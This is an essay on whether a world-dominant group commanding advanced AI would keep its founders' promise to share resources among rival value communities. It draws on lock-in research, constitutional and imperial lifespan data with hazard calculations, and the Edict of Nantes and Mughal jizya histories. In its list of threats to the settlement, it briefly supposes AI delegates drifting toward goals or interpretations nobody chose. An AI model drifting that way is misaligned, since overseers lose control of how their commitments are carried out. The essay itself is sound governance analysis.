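# How long a ruling group would keep its founders' promise to share power and resources among different values

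## The founders' promise and what would count as keeping it

In political thought, pluralism is the idea that people whose values conflict should each have room to live by them. Pluralist arrangements usually rest on a balance of power, in which courts, elections and rival groups stop any one side from taking everything. Writers on the long-run future have considered a world without that balance, where a controlling group, which could be a state, company, coalition or single person, commands advanced AI and no outside power can overrule it. The controlling group could still choose pluralism, and the question is how long that choice would last.

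Suppose the group's AI systems reliably do what it asks, and its founders hold fairly ordinary humane values. They want human beings to live long, healthy, free lives. Three communities want other things. One is religious and wants to devote what it has to worship. Another cares only about pleasure and would fill whole star systems with minds in bliss. The third wants as much of space as possible left untouched. The founders think all three are mistaken, but they still reserve 10% of all future resources for each community, 30% in total, and promise that each may use its share as it sees fit. This division of resources and freedoms is the settlement, and the three communities are its recipients.

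### Why a group that could keep everything might share

Doubt about their own values could be reason enough for the founders to share power. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a person who is unsure which moral view is right should probably prefer a diverse future to one committed entirely to a single value system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* contains a toy model of one benefit. Suppose one person in 10,000 would, after reflection, reach the correct moral view and devote most of their resources to it. A ruling group of 100 people then has about a 1% chance of including at least one such person, and adding more people raises that chance.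 Together with similar models of other costs and benefits, this model puts the ideal number of powerholders somewhere between 10,000 and a million. That range depends heavily on the inputs, and Forethought's best guess is that the true optimum is higher, because the models leave out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness. Diversity may also improve the rulers' thinking by giving them people to argue with, which a lone ruler surrounded by yes-men lacks.

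But that model counts people with power, and the recipients have only what the group lets them keep. Forethought concedes in its essay on moral diversity that people without power may lack the AI labour to develop their ideas. They also may not dare to press those ideas on rulers whose goodwill they need. So a doubting founder gains much more from a share that the recipients hold securely than from one the group can take back.

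The founders might also expect to gain from moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria cares about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. She starts giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, he stops eating meat in return, and both think the exchange makes the world better. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to whole civilisations in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). If a majority with common-sense values took the Milky Way and a minority that wants the greatest possible total well-being took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly all of what they want.

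If the founders care mostly about what happens nearby, they lose little by their own values when they give away distant resources. The gains from trade are smaller when both sides always want more of the same resources. They can also be small between people whose values seem similar. Two faiths that agree on the importance of worship but disagree about the god have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

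Fairness is another reason to share. Extreme concentration of power is unfair in itself, and it often comes about through illegitimate methods such as coups. Founders who remember how they came to power may feel they owe the 30%.

A promise kept for only one generation does little to serve any of these reasons, because people will use most of the resources long after the founding. If total output grows by 2% a year, about 3% of everything the economy produces over two centuries comes in the first fifty years and about 12% in the first hundred. A group that gave each community its 10% annually for a century and then stopped would have handed over about an eighth of what it owed for the two centuries. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider spans of millions and even trillions of years, of which a century is a tiny fraction.

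### A promise with no authority above it

Some founders may have made their promise earlier, before anyone knew who would win. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that rivals would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Forethought's 2026 essay works through a case with numbers. Two powers have even odds of winning. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1, and each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets (its utility is the logarithm of its resources). If $p$ is a side's chance of winning, the contest is worth as much to it as a certain

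$$10{,}000^{p} \times 1^{1-p} = 10{,}000^{p}$$

units. At even odds that comes to 100 units, against 5,000 from an equal split, so both sides should sign. The stronger side goes on preferring the equal split until its chance of winning passes about 92%. Once it has actually won, $p$ is 1, and keeping the bargain costs it half of everything it holds. The deal was a very good one for both parties, and the winner now has no self-interested reason to honour it.

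This is a commitment problem. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) retells the best-known version, a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A rich elite sets taxes and the poor can revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the elite would rather offer transfers than fight. But the poor can foresee that the elite will cancel the transfers once the threat of revolt fades, so they turn the offer down and revolt. Extending the vote to the poor solves the problem, because the elite cannot easily take it back. The general rule is that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies this rule to humans and AI.

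The recipients are in a worse position than the poor in that model. They cannot revolt with any hope of success, and they have no vote that binds the group. No court can send officers against it, and no rival stands to gain from its bad behaviour. Creating an enforcer would also be hard, because any body strong enough to coerce the group would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. AI systems built to hold the group to its terms might be an exception.

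Goldstein and Salib doubt the premise. They note that no institution in history has had the uncontested military and economic dominance that the scenario requires, and that liberal democracies have many devices for preventing it. They add that new weapons may give ordinary citizens more leverage over rulers, and that AI agents with goals of their own might bargain with the leaders they serve. These are decent reasons to think the scenario unlikely. They have much less bearing on what would happen if it came about, because recipients who keep real leverage are not living under a controlling group in the sense meant here. The point about history also makes durability harder to estimate, because every precedent comes from a ruler who had something to fear.

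None of this shows that the group will break its word. Its members might simply go on wanting to keep it, for centuries. The settlement lasts as long as they do, and four things could change what they want or what they do about it:

- Supreme authority passes to new leaders, in what can be called a handover, and the successors never made the promise.
- Factions, meaning subgroups that compete for control of the group, find that the recipients' shares would buy them support.
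- People who stay in power change their beliefs about whether the recipients should have what they have.
- AI delegates, the AI systems that interpret or carry out the settlement for the group, drift towards goals or readings that nobody chose.

### Four tests of survival

A ruling group can keep a document in force for centuries while the people it was meant to protect lose everything, so "the settlement survived" needs a definition that an observer could test. Four tests seem to cover what the founders promised.

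1. **Size.** Each community controls the promised fraction of all the resources that exist at the time of checking.
2. **Use.** Each community may do with its share what the founders allowed, including things the group finds pointless or repellent.
3. **Exchange.** The communities may trade with one another and with the group, and those agreements hold.
4. **Safety from threats.** Nobody extracts concessions from a community by threatening its members or the things it values.

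The second test is included because a community can own a great deal and still get nothing out of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of majority rule, where a majority may ban goods or activities that a minority prizes, even though the majority cares little about them. The religious community in the scenario could own a tenth of everything and still be banned from raising children in its faith.

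The third test follows from moral trade. The community that wants space left untouched may hold a few star systems with rocky planets that the founders' descendants would love to settle, while the ruling group may hold far larger regions that nobody wants to live in. Both would benefit from a swap, but a rule against transferring shares would prevent it, even if the founders wrote that rule to protect the recipients from bad bargains.

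Threats need a separate test because they can deprive people of their share without violating any clause about ownership. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. If Bob complies, Alice doesn't carry out the threat and has violated no clause about ownership, but Bob has less than he would if she had never existed. People with good values are perhaps less willing to make such threats, so they would usually lose out.

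The second and fourth tests are in tension, because complete freedom to use one's own resources includes the freedom to build things that other people have reason to fear. The founders would have to write some limit on that freedom into the terms, and any limit will give a later government an excuse to intervene.

Each test also needs a threshold. For size, a workable threshold is half of the promised fraction, so a community promised 10% has lost its share when it holds less than 5%. The figure is arbitrary, but without one fixed beforehand, the group could describe every loss as an adjustment.

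### Four ways for the settlement to fail

Open repeal is the simplest. The group announces that the 30% reverts to it, and everybody knows what has happened and when.

Dilution needs no announcement. Suppose the founders gave one community its 10% as a fixed stock, a list of named assets such as planets, power stations and computing centres. The community keeps every item on the list. Meanwhile the total grows by 2% a year. After $t$ years the community's share is

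$$s_t = \frac{10\%}{1.02^{\,t}}$$

Over 200 years the total grows about 52-fold and the community's share falls to about 0.19%, even though the group has broken no clause. The share halves every 35 years, so by the threshold above, the settlement would have failed this community within the founders' lifetimes. If the community's stock also grows, but at only 1% a year, its share after 200 years is about 1.4%. If its stock is fixed and the total grows at 5% a year, its share is about 0.0006%.

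How much this hurts depends on what the community wants. A religious community that asks for one world and its temples might be as content with 0.19% as with 10%, at least while nobody threatens it. The community that wants space left untouched has lost almost everything, because it cares about how much space stays untouched. Both have also lost bargaining power in any later dispute with the group.

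Founders who foresee this would promise a percentage, but a later government can reinterpret what the percentage applies to. If the clause reads "all accessible resources", the government can hold that the founders meant the resources accessible to them, and then every galaxy that ships reach afterwards belongs to the group. It can reinterpret the other clauses just as easily. "Freedom to use" can come to exclude creating new minds, which is the only use the pleasure-seeking community has for its share.

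Some tribunal, council or AI delegate has to decide what the promise's terms mean, and the ruling group can capture it by appointing loyal members or retraining the AI. Capture is worse than a single bad reading, which deprives the recipients of one clause, because it lets the group have any clause read as it likes from then on.

Capture is also the hardest failure to put a date on. On the day it happens, the recipients still hold their shares, use and trade them freely, and face no threats, so the settlement passes all four tests. It still makes sense to count the settlement as having failed that day, because the group can now take the recipients' resources lawfully. While the interpreter was independent, the group would have had to defy a ruling in public to take them, and some of its own members would have balked at that. An observer therefore has to watch who can appoint and dismiss the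 interpreters, and whether they ever rule against the group on something it cares about.

### Changes the founders would have accepted

The promise's terms will need to change at some point, and changing them does not always break the promise. An endorsed revision is a change whose procedure or reasons the founders would have accepted. Value drift is a change in what a person, group or AI system pursues that its earlier self did not intend and would not have approved.

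The same new rule can be a change the founders would have approved or a product of drift, depending on why it was adopted. Suppose that in year 150 researchers discover that the minds the second community builds, and believes to be in bliss, are suffering. The group and the community agree to forbid that design. The founders meant to let these people pursue pleasure, so they would very likely have approved. Now suppose there is no such discovery, and a later generation of rulers adopts the same rule because it finds the whole practice disgusting. In that case, the rule is a product of drift.

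Rulers themselves will find it harder to tell the two apart, because those whose values have drifted will usually be sure that the founders would have changed their minds too. Forethought's 2026 essay considers letting people void agreements that they misjudged, which raises the same difficulty. Somebody has to decide whether a party made a real mistake given what it could have known, or merely regrets the outcome. Procedures are easier to check than reasons, because an outsider can find out whether the recipients consented and whether the body named by the founders made the decision, without settling what the founders would have thought about digital minds.

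Founders could avoid the problem by forbidding any change, but that might well be a failure of its own. The prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make such agreements early, as *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, notes, but it also makes it hard for them to know what the agreements must cover. If one of the three communities split or died out, terms that nobody could amend would reserve a tenth of everything for a group that no longer existed. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracies do well partly because every policy in them is provisional. Voters don't need to recognise the best policy in advance if they can notice that things are going badly and reverse course. That ability is worth more when the future is harder to foresee and mistakes are easier to entrench, and both would be true here.

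The founders should therefore want the kind of institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, which is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Scheduled review is one such source. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But renegotiation favours whoever is stronger at the time, and under this settlement that is always the controlling group. If a review clause lets the group cut the recipients' shares without their consent, the promise guarantees them very little.

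Discussions of such arrangements often use the word "lock-in". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and a much smaller set of possibilities has non-trivial probability afterwards. Global value lock-in is the special case in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much-reduced set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The three researchers considered and rejected an older definition by Ord, under which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. That definition depends on who is able to make the change, which is hard to specify when the actors were designed not to want it. It is also the wrong definition for the settlement. The controlling group can always change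 the terms, so nothing it promised could count as lock-in, however faithfully it behaved.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers their definition of lock-in the best available but finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state from which escape is impossible, which leaves out the cases he considers central, where people in power could change course but never do. There is also no sharp line between "notable" and ordinary uncertainty. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which has three conditions: the effect could easily not have occurred, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and it predictably changes the expected value of the future. The founders' promise clearly meets the first condition, since the founders could have kept everything, but whether it meets the second is disputed.

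On either account, lock-in applies to a particular feature of the world, and the group's power is a different feature from the recipients' shares. MacAskill describes how a world government that is secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for twenty more, then use those twenty to gain forty. This process could make the group's rule nearly permanent, but it would protect the recipients only if the rulers put some of the same effort into binding themselves to the promise.

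## A starting estimate from constitutions, regimes and endowments

No group has ruled the whole world and made a promise like this one, so an estimate has to start from cases that resemble it in part. A constitution resembles the settlement because it is a promise by people in power about how they and their successors will use that power. Dictatorships and empires resemble the controlling group. Charitable endowments resemble the recipients' shares because both permanently tie property to a purpose that later generations may not care about. The estimate depends heavily on which comparison is used, because national constitutions have typically lasted about two decades and empires two or three centuries.

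*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) shows that survival estimates also depend on what counts as the end of a case. Treating each change of leader as the end of an autocratic regime underestimates the stability of such regimes by about 50%. If only transitions to democracy are counted, their survival is overestimated by about 100%, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy.

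### Constitutions and the arithmetic of survival

For *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton looked for every constitution that independent states other than the United Kingdom had adopted between 1789 and 2006, and found 792. Later constitutions had replaced 518 of them, governments had formally suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. They counted any change made through a constitution's own amendment procedure as an amendment, however large, and any revision that bypassed the procedure as a replacement. Their model, which accounts for constitutions still in force, estimates that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and 19% last to age 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa.

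In their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the same three political scientists put the median lifespan of national constitutions at nineteen years. The book's conclusion notes that Thomas Jefferson had proposed that constitutions expire after the same number of years.

To turn a lifespan into a forecast, one needs the hazard, the probability that something fails in a given year provided it has survived until then. Suppose the hazard is the same every year and call it $h$. The chance of surviving one year is $1-h$, and the chance of surviving $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$. When $h$ is small, that is very nearly

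$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

The median lifespan $m$ is the age at which $S$ equals one half, so

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{m} \approx \frac{0.693}{m}$$

A median of 19 years gives a hazard of about 3.6% a year. The chance of lasting a century is then about 2.6%, and of lasting two centuries about 0.07%, or one in 1,500.

These results depend on whether "nineteen years" is a mean or a median. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton 2014) describes it as the average predicted age at death. Under a constant hazard the mean lifespan is $1/h$, so a mean of 19 would imply a hazard of 5.3% and only a 0.5% chance of reaching 100. Treating 19 as the median fits the earlier survival curve much better, so 2.6% is the figure to use.

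### Hazards that fall with age

The hazard for constitutions doesn't seem to be constant, though. If it were, and half had gone by age 18, about 15% would reach 50, and the actual estimate is 19%. Elkins and colleagues concluded that the risk mostly declines with age, and they used a model that allows for this:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time-scale, and a $k$ below 1 means that the hazard falls with age. Fitting the curve to the two points gives a $k$ of about 0.86 and roughly a 5% chance that a constitution reaches 100 years. This estimate extrapolates well beyond most of the data, because few of the constitutions are older than fifty years.

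The oldest constitutions suggest something similar. States wrote 37 of them between 1789 and 1814, and according to Ginsburg and Melton the American and Norwegian ones are still in force. Sweden's lasted from 1809 to 1974. So three of the 37 reached 100, or 8%, and two passed or reached 200, when a constant hazard of 3.6% would lead one to expect none. (Ginsburg and Melton also report that only 14 of more than 900 later constitutions ever reached 100. This sounds worse than it is, since many of the 900 are too young to have had the chance.)

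The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. In a blog post, *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), Elkins gives a hazard that peaks at 2.7% a year at age fifteen and falls to about 2% by age fifty. Those rates are too low to fit the book's median, because a hazard that never exceeded 2.7% would give a median of at least 26 years.

A hazard could fall over time for two reasons. Constitutions may grow sturdier with age, as people learn the rules and come to expect that others will defend them. Or the fragile ones may fail early, leaving the sturdy ones behind. Suppose that half of all settlements are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.5% a year, and half are fragile, with a hazard of 10%. Even if no settlement becomes safer, the average hazard among the survivors falls from 5.25% at the start to about 1% after thirty years and 0.6% after fifty, because by then nearly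 all of them are sturdy.

If age itself protects a settlement, the founders should concentrate on getting it through the first few decades. If the decline comes from sorting, the settlement was sturdy or fragile from the start, and its type becomes clear only with time. Sorting also makes the average hazard a poor predictor of long-run survival. In this example, a founder who has no idea which type the settlement is should give it about an 18% chance of lasting 200 years, nearly all of it from the possibility that it is sturdy. The constant-hazard formula, using the average of 5.25%, gives 0.003%.

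Gaps in the historical record can also make the hazard appear to fall as promises age. If rulers break a promise within months, historians may never list it. Depending on which cases are missing, the young promises that are listed will look safer than they were, or the old ones will look more typical than they are. Famous survivors are particularly misleading. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the 2009 book, compares the US constitution to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122. Under the book's model, the constitution has many features that should shorten its life, so its survival is a poor reason for founders to copy it.

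### Dictatorships and empires

Geddes and colleagues recorded all 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, often informal, that determine who can belong to the leadership group and whether that group can restrain the dictator. By this definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, one under the shahs and one under the clerics. The data cover 4,587 country-years. If all 280 regimes had collapsed within the period, the average hazard would be 280 divided by 4,587, or 6.1% a year, which corresponds to a median lifespan of about 11 years. The true hazard is somewhat lower because some of the regimes were still in power in 2010.

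Regimes run by a party seem to last longer than other authoritarian regimes. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* builds on Geddes's earlier view that party autocracies are more resilient than military or "personalist" (one-person) ones. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find that military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones, and that a dictator who concentrates power in himself makes a military-led regime more durable but a party-led regime less so. Officers under pressure often negotiate a return to the barracks, where they still have careers. Members of a controlling group would have no such careers to return to, so party regimes are probably the closer match, and a group that began as a council or party might become less durable if one leader took it over.

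Empires have lasted far longer. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an empire's rate of collapse doesn't depend on its age, so the constant-hazard formula applies directly. Its 41 empires, from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, lasted about 220 years on average. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires and found a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, close to the median of 207 that a constant hazard with that mean would give. The same pattern can appear on a much shorter scale. *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two millennia, with a half-life of ten years.

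But these lifespans depend on where historians draw the boundaries. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires count as one polity, while each Chinese dynasty counts as a new one. If Rome were divided by dynasty too, its span of more than a thousand years would become several much shorter ones.

The table below applies the constant-hazard formula to each class. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of a democratic constitution at sixteen years, and the second row uses that estimate.

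| Comparison class | Yearly hazard | Survives 100 years | Survives 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| National constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | 3.6% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Democratic constitutions (Alberts and colleagues) | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| Autocratic regimes (Geddes and colleagues) | at most 6.1% | at least 0.2% | at least 0.0005% |
| Empires, 41 cases (Arbesman) | 0.45% | 63% | 40% |
| Empires, 168 cases (Ciliberti) | 0.34% | 71% | 51% |

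### Endowments and the people who can alter them

Some private commitments have lasted longer than most of these states. A charitable trust is property that trustees hold for a public purpose, and in English and American law it can continue forever. A waqf is the equivalent in Islamic law. Its founder permanently dedicates land or buildings, which nobody may then sell, to a mosque, a school, a hospital or sometimes the founder's own descendants.

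Under the doctrine of *cy-près* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a judge can redirect a trust whose purpose has become impossible to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States had abolished slavery by the time the case was decided in 1867, so the highest court in Massachusetts directed the money to the education of freed people. Jackson would very probably have approved. In the same judgment, the court struck down his gift to the campaign for women's rights because it held that a charity could not exist to change the law. The court that gave Jackson's wishes force after his death therefore also decided which of them to uphold.

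Rulers have treated endowments more harshly. In 1547 the English government dissolved the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead, and much of the property went to the Crown. In 1826 the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II began to bring waqfs under a central ministry, which gave the state control of their income. In 1952 Egypt abolished the waqfs that benefited families.

A yearly hazard for this class is hard to estimate because the endowments people remember are mostly the ones that lasted. Treating each endowment as a separate case is also a problem, since a single government decision ended the chantries together, including some that had run smoothly for centuries. The three communities under the settlement would be in the same position, because their shares all depend on one authority. The settlement also lacks the court that a trust normally has above its trustees. The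 most relevant part of the history of endowments is what happened when the ruler wanted the property, and that record is discouraging.

### A regime can last while its promises do not

The figures for dictatorships and empires measure how long rulers stayed in power, and a regime can easily outlast its policies. Norway's constitution has been in force since 1814, but Norwegian scholars have counted 316 amendments. The original text barred Jews and Jesuits from the kingdom. Parliament lifted the ban on Jews in 1851, after 37 years, and the ban on Jesuits in 1956, after 142. Both changes were improvements, but the same procedure can also remove protections for an unpopular minority.

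Elkins and colleagues found that ease of amendment was among the strongest predictors that a constitution would last. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age fifty, against 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. They explain that an executive who wants more power than the constitution allows will amend it if that is easy, but may discard it if amendment is hard. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia all got around term limits by amending their constitutions, which still count as having survived.

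So some of that 70% consists of rulers getting their way, and the hazard for constitutions may well understate the hazard for a clause that the rulers dislike. But provisions can survive when a constitution is replaced. Across 92 features, new constitutions correlate at 0.53 with the ones they replace, compared with 0.98 for constitutions before and after amendment.

The book's other two protective features need similar care. One is inclusion, meaning that many people took part in making the constitution or have a say in government under it. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *The Netherlands Constitution*, explain that people who know the terms and feel attached to them may join to defend them. This works only if they can act. In the 2007 study, public ratification lengthened the lives of constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies. The founders might therefore gain little durability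 by inviting all three communities to help draft the settlement, unless their participation also changed what members of the controlling group were willing to defend.

Specificity, the level of detail, looks more promising. The researchers had expected long constitutions to be brittle but found them slightly more durable than short ones. Detail shows that the parties managed to agree, and it makes violations easier to recognise in a crisis. The founders could specify what "all accessible resources" means, but they would still need somebody inside the group to object when a later government read the clause differently.

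### Whether past instability is a guide

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman at Forethought, argues that the past failures of governments are not strong evidence that a government with advanced AI would fail. Foreign powers brought down many earlier governments: Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. A group that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies. Leaders also aged and died, which medicine or AI might prevent. New technologies favoured new values, as when farming encouraged hierarchy or the printing press helped Protestantism spread, but these upheavals would stop once nothing important was left to invent. Coups usually needed soldiers to take part or stand aside, which an army of loyal AI systems would not do.

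Centuries of upheaval could still be followed by a future that settles down for good. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but still ends up in one slot.

This seems right, and it is a strong reason to adjust the 2.6% figure. Ciliberti likewise thinks that large empires were most likely to collapse because of rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. But it is unclear how much of the hazard would go away. Suppose that outside shocks account for half of the hazard for constitutions and that world dominance removes all of them. The hazard then falls from 3.6% to 1.8% a year, and the chance of lasting a century rises to about 16%, but the chance of lasting two centuries is still under 3%. An even chance of lasting two centuries requires a hazard of about 0.35%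 a year, so roughly nine-tenths of the original 3.6% would have to disappear.

The constitutional evidence gives some reason to doubt that world dominance would make the promise last longer. Elkins and colleagues treat the executive's ambition as the main threat to a constitution, and crises partly as opportunities to act on it. World dominance would not make a ruler less ambitious. More than half of constitutions survive major shocks such as wars and coups, and executives sometimes overthrow a constitution when there is no crisis. About half of all replacement constitutions took effect without a regime transition in the preceding three years.

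The absence of other states also removes some of the pressure on a ruling group to behave well. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. They say a unified world would lack this source of instability. For the recipients this is a disadvantage, because members of a group that mistreated them would never see a neighbour doing better. Ginsburg and Melton describe how the Netherlands, a small state exposed to larger ones, championed international law partly to strengthen stability at home. A controlling group would not have this motive because it would face no larger states.

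Like the founders' promise, constitutions have no outside guarantor, so they are a better comparison than contracts or trusts. According to Elkins and colleagues, constitutions last when citizens and elites can agree on what counts as a violation and resist it together. A ruler who expects resistance leaves the rules alone. Even with that protection, half of all constitutions end within about two decades. The recipients of the founders' promise cannot resist a violation, so only members of the controlling group could do so.

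Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that very long stability would be feasible, and they say little about whether anyone would choose it. They also concede that they cannot identify and rule out every way an institution's values might drift. If they are right about feasibility, a controlling group could keep almost any policy in place for a million years, including taking back the 30%. The stable state that MacAskill compares to a ball coming to rest could then be one in which the recipients have nothing.

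### A number to start from

The empire figures suggest a hazard of about 0.3% a year for a settlement that lasts as long as its rulers do, if those rulers are no more secure than past emperors, and the constitution figures suggest about 3.6% for a promise that rulers find inconvenient. The true hazard could fall outside this range, because a world-dominant group might be much more secure than Rome, and a single unpopular clause might be much less secure than a whole constitution. A hazard of 1% is close to the geometric mean of the two estimates, and it gives the promise a 37% chance of lasting one century and a 14% chance of lasting two.

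Since nobody knows which hazard rate applies, it makes more sense to average the survival chances than to pick one rate. With equal weight on rates of 0.3%, 1% and 3.6% a year, the settlement has about a 38% chance of lasting a century, 23% of lasting two and 8% of lasting five. The equal weights are a judgement and should change with evidence about how the group works internally. About four-fifths of the two-century figure comes from the 0.3% case, so the estimate depends mostly on whether rulers would keep a promise to people they don't need to please for as long as past empires held power.

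## Grants that later rulers withdrew or narrowed

Average lifespans give a rough idea of how long a promise might last, and the five histories below show how later rulers withdrew or narrowed one. The list includes only promises that were changed, so it can't show how often this happens. Some rulers have kept their promises. Finland, for example, has respected the autonomy of the Swedish-speaking Åland Islands for more than a century and has widened it twice, though an international guarantee helped at the start.

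### The Edict of Nantes, 1598 to 1685

Henry IV of France signed the Edict of Nantes in April 1598 to end 36 years of intermittent war between the country's Catholic majority and its Calvinist minority, the Huguenots. The edict gave Huguenots freedom of conscience throughout the kingdom and allowed them to hold office and to worship publicly in specified places. They still had to pay the Catholic tithe and could not worship in Paris or within five leagues of it.

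On paper the edict was "perpetual and irrevocable". The parlements, high courts that registered royal laws, accepted it as fundamental law, although Rouen's did not do so until 1609. Special courts with both Protestant and Catholic judges heard disputes. The Huguenots also held fortified towns, and the king paid 180,000 écus a year towards the garrisons. The right to worship was permanent under the edict, but Henry put the military terms that protected it in a separate royal warrant, which had to be renewed every eight years.

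The Huguenots lost their defences first. Henry cut the subsidies as his position grew stronger. After his assassination in 1610, his widow, Marie de' Medici, confirmed the edict within a week and renewed the warrant the next year. In the 1620s their son Louis XIII fought three wars against Huguenot rebels. The peace of 1622 left the Huguenots two major strongholds, La Rochelle and Montauban, and the peace of 1626 barred La Rochelle from keeping a war fleet. Cardinal Richelieu, the king's chief minister, then took La Rochelle after a fourteen-month siege. With the Peace of Alès in 1629, the king abolished the Huguenots' remaining fortresses and political rights but confirmed their religious ones. The crown had a serious argument for this, since no king could easily tolerate an armed minority that rebelled and accepted English help.

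For the next three decades the Huguenots lived fairly securely under a promise that they could no longer defend. Enforcement varied from year to year with court politics and France's foreign relations. This period resembles the founders' settlement more than any other in this history.

After Louis XIV took personal charge of the government in 1661, his officials began to read the Edict of Nantes as narrowly as they could. One article allowed worship wherever Huguenots had held it publicly several times in the first eight months of 1597. Commissioners now asked congregations to prove this with documents more than sixty years old, and the government demolished hundreds of churches whose congregations could not do so. Officials also treated whatever the edict did not expressly permit as forbidden. For instance, the edict set no hour for funerals, so the government confined Protestant funerals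 to dawn and dusk.

In 1679 Louis abolished the last of the mixed courts. In 1681 he allowed Protestant children to convert at the age of seven against their parents' wishes, although the edict had forbidden anyone to entice children away from their parents' religion. Officials also began lodging soldiers in Protestant homes to force the occupants to convert. When Louis revoked the edict in October 1685, he said that most Huguenots had already become Catholics, so it no longer served a purpose. He gave Protestant ministers two weeks to convert or leave and forbade other Protestants to leave. Estimates of how many fled anyway run as high as 400,000. Non-Catholics in France did not regain their civil rights until 1787.

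The Edict of Nantes lasted 87 years, and Protestants held fortresses for the first 31. Keeping the fortresses might not have saved the edict, because they also gave the crown a reason to attack. An observer watching the courts would have recorded the edict's failure by 1679 at the latest, six years before the crown openly repealed it. By then, many congregations had already lost their churches because of how officials interpreted the edict while it was still in force.

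### The jizya in Mughal India, 1564 to 1679

The jizya was a tax that Islamic states levied on non-Muslim subjects, traditionally in return for protection and exemption from military service. Akbar, the Muslim emperor of a mostly Hindu population in northern India, ended a tax on Hindu pilgrims in 1563 and abolished the jizya in 1564, though some historians date its lasting abolition to around 1580. He gradually developed a policy of *sulh-i kul*, "peace with all", under which people of every religion could serve the state.

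Akbar's grant had much weaker legal protection than Henry's because it was an emperor's order, which any later emperor could replace. Its main protection was political, since Akbar relied on Hindu Rajput princes as generals and governors and married into their families.

Some theologians hoped that Akbar's son Jahangir would end the policy when he came to the throne in 1605. Jahangir did not reimpose the jizya, and neither did his son Shah Jahan, although Shah Jahan ordered the demolition of newly built temples in the 1630s. Aurangzeb, Akbar's great-grandson, seized the throne in 1658 after a war against his brothers. In 1665 he set customs duties at 2.5% for Muslim merchants and 5% for Hindu ones, and two years later he removed the duty for Muslims only. He reimposed the jizya in April 1679, 115 years after Akbar abolished it. The tax had three fixed rates based on wealth, and women, children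 and the destitute were exempt. According to the chronicler Khafi Khan, a crowd in Delhi blocked the emperor's way to the mosque in protest, and he had elephants driven through the crowd.

Historians disagree about why Aurangzeb reimposed the tax. Jadunath Sarkar, whose multi-volume history of the reign appeared between 1912 and 1924, saw it as part of a sustained effort to establish Islamic rule and press Hindus to convert. Satish Chandra, writing in the 1960s, thought politics explained it better. Aurangzeb had ruled for more than twenty years before he acted, which is hard to explain if religious zeal was his main motive. By 1679 he faced trouble in Rajasthan and the prospect of a long war in the south, and the tax could rally Muslim opinion and provide paid work for clerics. Others have pointed to the strain on the treasury.

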